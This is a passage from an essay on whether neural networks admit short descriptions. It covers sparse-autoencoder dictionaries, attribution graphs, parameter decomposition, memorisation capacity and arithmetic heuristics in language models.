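2 × 2,304 × 16,384 ≈ 75.5 million

One layer of the model has about 78 million weights. A set of these dictionaries, one for each of the 26 layers, would contain almost as many numbers as the layers themselves. A dictionary with a million entries for a single layer would contain 4.6 billion numbers, more than the model's 2.6 billion parameters.

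Ayonrinde and colleagues answer that a description needs to include the dictionary only once, so the dictionary's length matters less as the amount of text grows. Their way of counting also gives a reason not to make dictionaries as sparse as possible. The sparsest dictionary would have an entry for every possible 128-token passage, so each token would need only one entry. But for GPT-2, naming an entry in that dictionary would take 13,993 bits, about ten times as many as the real dictionary uses per token and more than writing out the activity directly.

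The same reasoning applies to feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. Suppose that features A and B are each active on 10% of tokens. Recording whether a feature with probability p is active takes on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per token, so A and B together take 0.94 bits. An SAE could instead learn three entries: "A alone", "B alone" and "both". This always makes the strengths sparser, because one entry replaces two whenever A and B occur together. If A and B are independent, they coincide on 1% of tokens and the three entries take 0.95 bits, slightly more than before. If they coincide on 8% of tokens, the three entries take only 0.69 bits. Description length therefore favours the extra entry only when the combination is common enough, whereas a penalty on the number of active entries favours it every time.

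These comparisons all use a record of the raw activity as the baseline, which is the wrong one for a description of the trained network. Anyone with the weights and the text can compute the activity on every token, so they don't need a record of it. For a million tokens, GPT-2's feature strengths take 1.4 billion bits, while the text takes at most 16 million bits and the layer's weights, at 16 bits each, take about 113 million bits. A dictionary shortens a list of what the layer represented on each token. To replace the weights, a description also needs rules that determine which features become active on new text.

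### Dictionaries for untrained networks

A control experiment shows that a readable dictionary may reveal little about a model's weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* had instead kept the dictionary close to random.

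Heap and colleagues scored each feature by having a language model describe the text that activated it, then use the description to judge whether tokens marked in other passages would activate it too. For the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. Reconstruction scores were also often similar. The gap was wider in the smallest model. As a further control, they fed the trained models fresh noise in place of every token, and the description scores fell nearly to chance.

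Random weights can preserve structure that is already in the text. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of a few directions out of many, x = Fz, where the columns of F are the directions and most of z is zero. After multiplication by any weight matrix W,

Wx = (WF)z

The result is again a sum of the same few features, but their directions have changed. The word "trainers" has its own vector at the input, and an untrained network passes a version of it from layer to layer. An SAE can find that vector, and a language model can easily label it.

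The experiment does not show how much of a real dictionary has this origin. Heap and colleagues found that features in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while features in the random models still responded to only one or a few words. For example, one feature in a trained model responded to phrases about economic development. They also cite an earlier study of chess models, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They argue that the usual scores fail to measure what training adds, but they do not claim that SAEs miss it.

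The random models are extremely compressible, since a program can regenerate all their weights from a random seed and the mean and variance of each matrix. Yet the SAEs for the largest model had about 262,000 entries per layer, many with good labels. A long, readable dictionary can therefore describe the activity of a network whose weights contain almost no information. Similarly, frozen spatial filters can work well without containing anything learned.

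### Replacing part of a model with features

To describe computation, researchers need to know how one layer's features produce the next layer's. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built what they call a replacement model. It keeps the original attention layers but replaces the MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature in the transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. If aₘ contains the strengths of the features that read at layer m, the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ is

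ŷₗ = Σ Dₘₗ aₘ, summed over all m ≤ ℓ

where Dₘₗ contains the vectors that those features write at layer ℓ. Allowing a feature to write to many layers keeps the description of a computation shorter. A transcoder built one layer at a time showed a chain of seven features for "Copenhagen", one after another, where the cross-layer version showed only features in the first layer. If the original model really does use such a chain, the shorter account is less faithful to it.

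The largest transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token, and an average reconstruction error of 11.5%. The full replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. Ameisen and colleagues tested it only on tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This excluded the easy cases, so agreement on ordinary text might be higher. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features, about 235 of them active per token, had a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

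The replacement is also much longer than the original. If the 10 million features are spread evenly over the transcoder's 17 layers, each has one vector for reading and an average of nine for writing, or about 100 million vectors in total. The layers of an 18-layer transformer 4,000 numbers wide would hold only about 830,000 vectors of the same length. That width is probably an overestimate for a small model, but even so the replacement would be about 120 times as long as the layers it helps to explain. Any shortening therefore has to come from the explanation of particular predictions.

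### Attribution graphs

To explain a single prediction, Ameisen and colleagues first correct the replacement model. They add an error term wherever its output differs from the original's on that prompt, and fix the attention weights at their original values. The corrected model then matches the original exactly on that prompt, but nobody can interpret the error terms. With everything else fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features:

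contribution of s to t = strength of s × weight from s to t

An attribution graph is a diagram of the largest contributions. Before pruning, an average of 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens through features, and the rest came from error terms.

Full graphs can have millions of connections even for short prompts, so the researchers remove the less important parts. They measure a graph's completeness as the share of the important inputs that come from features or tokens. In one example, about an invented acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87 for completeness, and a graph with 55 nodes scored 0.70.

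*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features related to Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". There is also a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

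This experiment is evidence that the model reuses a step that takes a place as its argument. A description of the model could state that step once and list the capitals separately. However, the fit is imperfect, because changing the answer took a stronger intervention for places that were not US states.

Addition shows a similar kind of reuse. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one feature responds when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9, and promotes answers that end in 5. The same feature can help compute 36 + 59 and 16 + 89, so the model does not need a separate entry for each sum. But a description in terms of features is still much longer than the rule for addition. In the smaller 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues identified 2,931 features that were prominent on two-digit sums.

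Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they think their accounts capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They chose their published examples from these successes. Their estimate is subjective, so it can't be converted into the share of the model's behaviour that the graphs explain.

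The graphs fail partly because they take attention as given. If an induction head completes a second "Aunt" with "Sally", the graph shows only a link from the first "Sally" to the answer, not how the head matched the second "Aunt" with the first. For the same reason, the graphs don't show how the model selects an answer to a multiple-choice question.

Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and features became less general as the transcoder grew. Researchers group such features by hand to make the graph readable. This shortens the description, but they have to decide which differences between features to ignore.

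Graphs for single prompts do not automatically combine into a description of the whole model. The transcoder's fixed weights between features apply to every prompt, but many of the large weights have no effect because they connect features that are never active together. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues could filter out most of these weights by looking only at features active on sums, but they found the fixed weights hard to interpret for the model as a whole.

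The graphs also describe the replacement model, which may reach the same output as the original by different steps. When a feature was changed, the effects one layer later were fairly similar in the corrected replacement and the original, but the differences grew over later layers. The graphs are better evidence about the main steps of a computation than about its details.

### Splitting the weights themselves

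Parameter decomposition divides the model's own weights into pieces that add up to the original, rather than building a substitute. The aim is for each input to need only a few pieces. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first such method, which took too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings for practical use. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version that takes less computation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) developed it further and applied it to a complete language model, although one with only 67 million parameters and four layers.

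The method writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices plus a remainder Δ:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

A piece uvᵀ takes the dot product of its input with v and outputs u scaled by the result. For a 768 by 768 weight matrix, describing one piece takes 1,536 numbers, compared with 589,824 for the full matrix. The method can use more pieces than the matrix has rows, so it can separate mechanisms in superposition.

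A second network estimates the importance of every piece at every token, from 0 to 1. During training, the researchers turn each piece down to some level between its importance and 1, and require the model's output to stay the same. They also penalise high importance to minimise the number of pieces marked as necessary. The 2025 method chose the levels at random, and the 2026 method also searches for the combination of levels that changes the output most.

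Testing many combinations of pieces rules out a trivial answer. Someone could invent a separate piece for every training example and reproduce all the outputs by using each piece only on its own example. This would be an enormous lookup table, unrelated to how the model works. The table fails if other examples' pieces can also be partly active, because the pieces interfere with each other.

Bushnaq and colleagues allowed the method up to 38,912 pieces. The method used 9,972, of which an average of 205 were important at each token. The table shows the model's loss with different pieces switched on and the remainder Δ left out. The last column gives the fraction of the original training it took to reach the same loss.

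| Pieces switched on | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Each piece at a random level between its importance and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With only the important pieces, the model typically gives the right token about 79% of the probability that the original gives it. This sounds better than the compute score of 11.8% because, late in training, a small improvement takes a lot of extra compute. The GPT-4 dictionary had a similar compute score, 10%, though it replaced the activity of only one layer. But GPT-4 is much larger, and the comparison is fair only if both models were trained with similar efficiency.

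The decomposition used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces, by a slightly stricter count, as its capacity varied from half to four times the original. In transcoders for the same model, the number of features used grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. This is some evidence that the number of pieces reflects the model's structure more than the researchers' settings.

The pieces can also show that several attention heads share a mechanism, which then needs to be described only once rather than separately for each head. In the second layer, one head attends mainly to the previous token, and several others do so to a lesser degree. A single pair of pieces, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix, accounts for much of this behaviour in all of them. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply.

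The decomposition takes fewer numbers than the original weights in some layers but not in others. The second layer uses 386 pieces in its attention matrices, at 1,536 numbers each, and 462 in its MLP block, at 3,840 numbers each. These pieces take about 2.4 million numbers, a third as many as the layer's 7.1 million weights. But the other layers use two to four times as many pieces. If they have a similar mix of attention and MLP pieces, all 9,972 pieces take about 28 million numbers, the same as the weights they replace. Keeping all 38,912 pieces, as in the most accurate version, would take at least 60 million numbers.

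The saving is much clearer for a single token, where 205 pieces make up about 2% of those in use. But this count leaves out the function that gives each piece's importance in context. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) includes that function in its description of a piece, along with the directions the piece reads and writes. In the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, the function is a transformer that takes in activity from every layer of the original model. Without this second network, someone who had all the pieces would not know which 205 to use.

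The importance estimates are also incomplete. After 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces, the altered model's predictions diverged from the original's by 0.83. After 320 steps the divergence was 40, and the output no longer resembled the original's. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a useful description doesn't have to hold under every such combination, because an extensive search can exploit tiny effects that never matter in practice. They don't yet know how much robustness is enough.

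The length of an explanation can depend on how the pieces left out of it are treated. After the text "< u , v", the model predicts ">". Fourteen pieces are enough to make this prediction when all the others are switched off, but they fail when a search can partly switch the others on. A graph for closing the bracket after "< u", which had to withstand such a search, contained 162 pieces.

Bushnaq and colleagues also tested whether they could change the model by editing one piece. They found one that responds to the start of an emoticon, such as a colon, and changed the direction it writes so that the model would complete emoticons with "o", as in a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects. Fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same behaviour with fewer side effects, and the researchers say they picked an easy case. Still, they chose the edit by reading the weights, without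 training on examples of the new behaviour.

A catalogue with one line for each of the 9,972 pieces would fill about 200 pages. Many of the lines could be informative because, according to an automated test, the pieces respond to about as coherent a set of inputs as transcoder features do. But the catalogue would not explain how the pieces interact, and there are about 50 million pairs of them. Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study how pieces combine in the activation functions of the MLP neurons, and their graphs cannot compute the model's output without the model.

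## Stored facts and rare rules that no motif shortens

Even a perfect dictionary or decomposition might leave most of a network without a short description, because much of what the network has learned may not repeat. In Lillicrap and Kording's example, adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that one in a famous song is red. No general rule yields all these facts, and *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* argues that most of the information in a working model is of this kind. It contrasts brains with a gas, which physicists can describe by its temperature and pressure because all its atoms are alike.

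Facts do share a format. A description could state "X was founded in year Y" once, but it would still have to give the year for every X. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) sets a lower limit on the number of parameters that arbitrary facts require. The reason is a matter of counting. If each of K questions can have any of V answers, there are Vᴷ possible tables, and a network needs different weights for each, so

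bits needed ≥ K log₂ V

Storing a founding year from a 500-year range takes about 9 bits, so storing the years for 1,000 universities takes about 9,000 bits, no matter how many circuits the network reuses to recall them.

### How many bits a parameter can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much of this information a transformer can hold. They invented up to 20 million people and drew each person's gender, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random. Multiplying the number of options for each gives the information per person, not counting the name:

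log₂(2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47.6 bits

They trained models on short biographies of these people and calculated the stored information from the loss on the words that carry facts. A birth city, for example, takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits. A model that gives the right city a probability of one half is missing one bit, so it has stored 6.6 bits.

When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored up to about two bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Width and depth made little difference, and models without MLP blocks did about as well. Rounding the weights from 16 bits to 8 did not reduce the stored information, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. After further training on questions about half of the people in the training data, the models could answer questions about the other half, which shows that they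 had learned more than strings of words.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, removed even the sentences. Their training data were sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 options, so a sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits and has no pattern to learn. If p(x) is the probability that the trained model gives to sequence x, then for N sequences

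bits memorised = 704N − Σ log₂ (1 / p(x))

As the researchers added data, the total information stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter in models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 sequences. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

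The rate depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same method to random labels in another family of small transformers and found 0.78 bits per parameter. The table shows what each rate would mean for a model with a billion parameters, whose weights take up 2,000 megabytes at 16 bits each.

| Source | Training data | Bits per parameter | Total for a billion parameters |
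|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | random tokens | 3.6 | 450 MB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 | 250 MB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | biographies, each fact seen 100 times | 1 | 125 MB |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | random labels | 0.78 | 98 MB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | as in the third row, with seven times as much junk text | about 0.05 | 6 MB |

At two bits per parameter, the model could store the details of 42 million invented people. Listing them at 50 per page would take 840,000 pages, and no library of motifs could shorten the list because the details are random.

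### Capacity and content

An ordinary model holds less arbitrary information than these capacities suggest. The experiments were designed to fill the model with random content, while a model trained on real text also needs its weights for grammar and other skills. Many real facts appear far fewer than 1,000 times in the training data, and the last row of the table shows how much useless text can interfere with learning them. The useless text in that experiment was biographies of 100 million other people, few of whom appeared often enough for the model to learn anything about them. Marking the useful biographies with a special token reduced the loss of capacity from a factor of 20 to a factor of two.

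Real text also has patterns that many passages share. When Morris and colleagues trained models on web pages, the models memorised more of particular passages until the data exceeded the models' capacity, then memorised less as they learned these patterns. With enough data, the models completed passages from the training set no more often than passages they had never seen. This does not show that arbitrary facts disappear, because the researchers counted as memorisation only information that a larger reference model lacked. A fact that many web pages repeat, such as the capital of France, would therefore count as generalisation even though no rule predicts it.

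*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) provides more direct evidence about ordinary models. Li asked them 1,400 factual questions, ranging from common knowledge to the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Across 93 models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the logarithm of a model's size accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy. At a given size, newer models improved by an estimated 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, whereas the trend in general benchmarks predicted 1.29. Developers have apparently learned to fit more skill into the same number of parameters, but not more facts. Li may overstate the link with size, because the study excluded questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong. Accuracy also doesn't measure what share of the weights the facts occupy.

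### Looking for the sports of 1,500 athletes

In *Fact Finding* (2023), a series of posts, a team at Google DeepMind tried to explain how the language model Pythia 2.8B stores and recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. The team isolated five MLP layers, with about 50,000 neurons, that receive the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname. The layers produce the right sport from this sum for 86% of a filtered set of athletes. Listing the sports of all 1,500 athletes in the study would take at most 1,500 × log₂ 3, or about 2,400 bits. The layers have roughly 256 million weights, which also do many other things.

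Adding the two vectors creates a difficulty. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball. A neuron that only adds up evidence from first names and surnames gives those two names the same combined total as "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan". If it is active for both players, it must also be active for at least one of the mixed names. The layers therefore have to detect combinations, which a single neuron could do by computing

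ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1)

where each name counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not.

The team first tested whether many neurons detect names in this way in parallel. Blocking the connections between the five layers lowered performance, so the layers depend on each other's results. Nine facts about Michael Jordan relied on largely different neurons, although one detector for the name could have served them all. The neurons that directly affected the answer typically did only about 23% of the combining, and earlier layers did the rest.

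The team then tested a two-stage process, in which early layers scramble each name into a nearly unique code and later layers look up the code. If this were right, the sport should be unreadable from the early layers' output. But a simple classifier could predict the sport from that output better than chance, and its accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. The early layers scramble the names to some extent, so a looser version of the idea may be true, but the team found that version extremely hard to test.

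One neuron was easier to interpret because it was more active for baseball players than for others. Replacing its activity with an average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron also responded to "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External links".

Google DeepMind's team argues that this failure was predictable. A network can recognise edges in photographs because edges appear in many photographs and help to identify objects. In pure memorisation, the cases share no property that predicts the answer, since otherwise the network could predict answers for new cases. A neuron partway through the lookup can therefore only represent an arbitrary mixture of cases, with a value of 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, for example. On this argument, the only complete step-by-step explanation is the lookup table itself.

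Few real tasks are pure memorisation. To form English plurals, a network can add "s" and memorise exceptions such as "children", and a description of the network can likewise give the rule and list the exceptions. A person's name also gives some clues about which sport they play. The argument applies only to what such rules miss, and it doesn't rule out other kinds of structure. For example, each neuron might provide only weak evidence about the answer, with the network adding up the evidence from thousands of them. We could describe that organisation of the table briefly, but the entries themselves would take just as long to describe.

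### Arithmetic by thousands of narrow rules

Even when a task has a short rule, a network that doesn't use it can still need a long description after reused motifs are accounted for. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama3-8B and three other language models add, subtract, multiply and divide. Using activation patching, they found that a few attention heads bring together the numbers and the operator, and that MLP blocks in the second half of the model produce the answer. For each operation, 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to keep most of the performance.

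Most of these 3,200 neurons each follow a narrow rule. For the prompt "226 − 68 =", one neuron activates because the result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even or falls within some interval. Each adds a little to the logit for 158, and together they make it the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

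They tested the account by removing all neurons that followed one type of rule. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Removing the neurons whose rules matched a particular problem also lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of other neurons. In the Pythia model they followed through training, the rules developed gradually, and they found no sign that the model used a different method first.

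Llama3-8B reads each whole number up to 1,000 as one token. About half a million sums have terms and a result within that range. A description of the 3,200 neurons the model uses for addition would be much shorter than a table of those sums, but much longer than the rule for addition. A description of Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for the last digits of two numbers would also fall between a table and the rule in length.

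The narrow rules repeat in form, as curve detectors do. A library could define "result between a and b" once and list the two numbers for each neuron. Nikankin and colleagues fitted 91% of the neurons to types of this kind, but they counted a neuron as a match if the problems that activated it most overlapped with the expected ones by more than 60%. An accurate description would therefore need many corrections, as well as the strength of each neuron's effect. Some of the model's wrong answers seem to come from these irregularities. On the problems it got wrong, the model had enough matching neurons, but their combined support for the correct number was slightly weaker. The researchers also chose the types by eye. Models that process numbers digit by digit might use a more regular method.

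### A power law for skills

How much a library of common parts would miss depends on how often a model uses the rare ones. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that what a network learns comes in separate units, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or another basic skill. They assume that networks learn the most useful quanta first, and that the k-th most common one helps with a share of predictions proportional to

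k^−(1 + α)

If each quantum reduces the loss by the same amount when the model uses it, the loss still to be removed after the model has learned n quanta is proportional to n^−α. If each quantum also needs the same number of parameters, this remaining loss falls as the same power of model size. This would explain why loss falls smoothly as models grow, even though each quantum is either learned or not.

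The Pythia models' loss falls with size at a rate of α ≈ 0.083. Michaud and colleagues tried to measure how common the quanta are by grouping 10,000 correctly predicted tokens according to which weights would most affect each prediction. Many of the groups made sense, including one for continuing a numbered sequence. From the group sizes, they estimated α at about 0.24, but with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The table shows the share of all uses that a library of the most common quanta would cover under each value of α.

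| Quanta in the library | Coverage if α = 0.083 | Coverage if α = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 90% |
| 1 million | 70% | 97% |

With the lower value, the result is close to that of the invented example of rules for Go. Halving the uncovered share would require a library about 4,200 times as long. With the higher value, 10,000 entries would cover most uses. The measurements are too rough to decide between these cases, so the hypothesis doesn't yet show that the remainder must be large.

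The table also includes quanta that a given model never learned. If a model has learned the million most common quanta and α is 0.083, the top 100 account for half of the times it uses one, and the top 10,000 for 80%. But if all quanta take equal space, the top 100 occupy only 0.01% of the weights devoted to quanta. A short library could therefore cover most of the model's usual behavior but almost none of its stored content.

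The hypothesis is uncertain. Michaud and colleagues confirmed it on an artificial task built from 500 puzzles, but in language models the loss on most tokens improves gradually with size. This could mean that many quanta contribute or that there are no separate units. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts the effect of size well but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps. Michaud and colleagues treat quanta as independent, though they suspect that some build on others. If so, a library could be much shorter than a list of skills.

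### A short program that reads a long table

Someone who thinks repeated parts make networks compressible could accept that the stored facts are incompressible but argue that this matters little. A person can understand a phone book without memorising it, by knowing that the names are in alphabetical order and each number is beside its name. Similarly, a trained model might be a short program that reads a long table. A description could then explain the program and state only the table's size, just as Lillicrap and Kording separate compact principles from data. It would still describe the trained network, because the program would be part of what the network learned.

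*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) gives a procedure for building MLP blocks that store a chosen set of facts. When these blocks were frozen and placed in a one-layer transformer, they needed at most three times as many parameters as trained blocks to store the same number of facts. A short procedure can therefore write a long table of facts into weights quite efficiently, though trained networks may not store facts in the same way.

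Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, partly separated memorisation from reasoning in trained weights. They split the weights into components according to curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. Goodfire's *understanding memorization via loss curvature* explains that moving weights that store one memorised item affects very few examples, so the average loss hardly changes, while moving weights that many examples use has a much larger effect. Removing the components linked to memorisation made the models worse at recalling facts, but they could still find facts in a passage they were given and reason logically.

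Arithmetic suffered along with factual recall, which is a problem for the reply. An explanation of how someone reads a phone book can leave out the entries because they take no part in the reading. But if the "table" also contains the narrow rules that models use to calculate, leaving it out would omit part of how they solve problems, as well as the facts they store.

For facts, the lookup may also be hard to separate from the table. In Pythia, the same five layers combine the athletes' names and supply the sports, with no clear boundary between the two. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, found that the attention heads that extract a fact about a subject often store links between subjects and attributes in their own weights, so the lookup contains part of the table. Allen-Zhu and Li compare stored knowledge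 to a safe with a combination lock. In models near full capacity, removing the last of L layers can destroy much more than 1/L of the facts.

Researchers can still treat such layers as a single unit that takes a name and returns a sport, and list its answers. This gives a short description of what the unit does for the names on the list, which would be enough for studying how later layers use the sport. But it doesn't explain how the weights produce those answers or predict the answer for any other name.

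Designers can also build the separation into the model. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) argues that standard transformers have no built-in way to look things up and must "simulate retrieval through computation". It adds a memory that the model searches by short sequences of tokens, and a gate that uses the context to control how much of each entry passes through. The early layers then no longer have to reconstruct fixed knowledge. The program for reading this memory is short, but the designers wrote much of it into the architecture, so it belongs to the training recipe.
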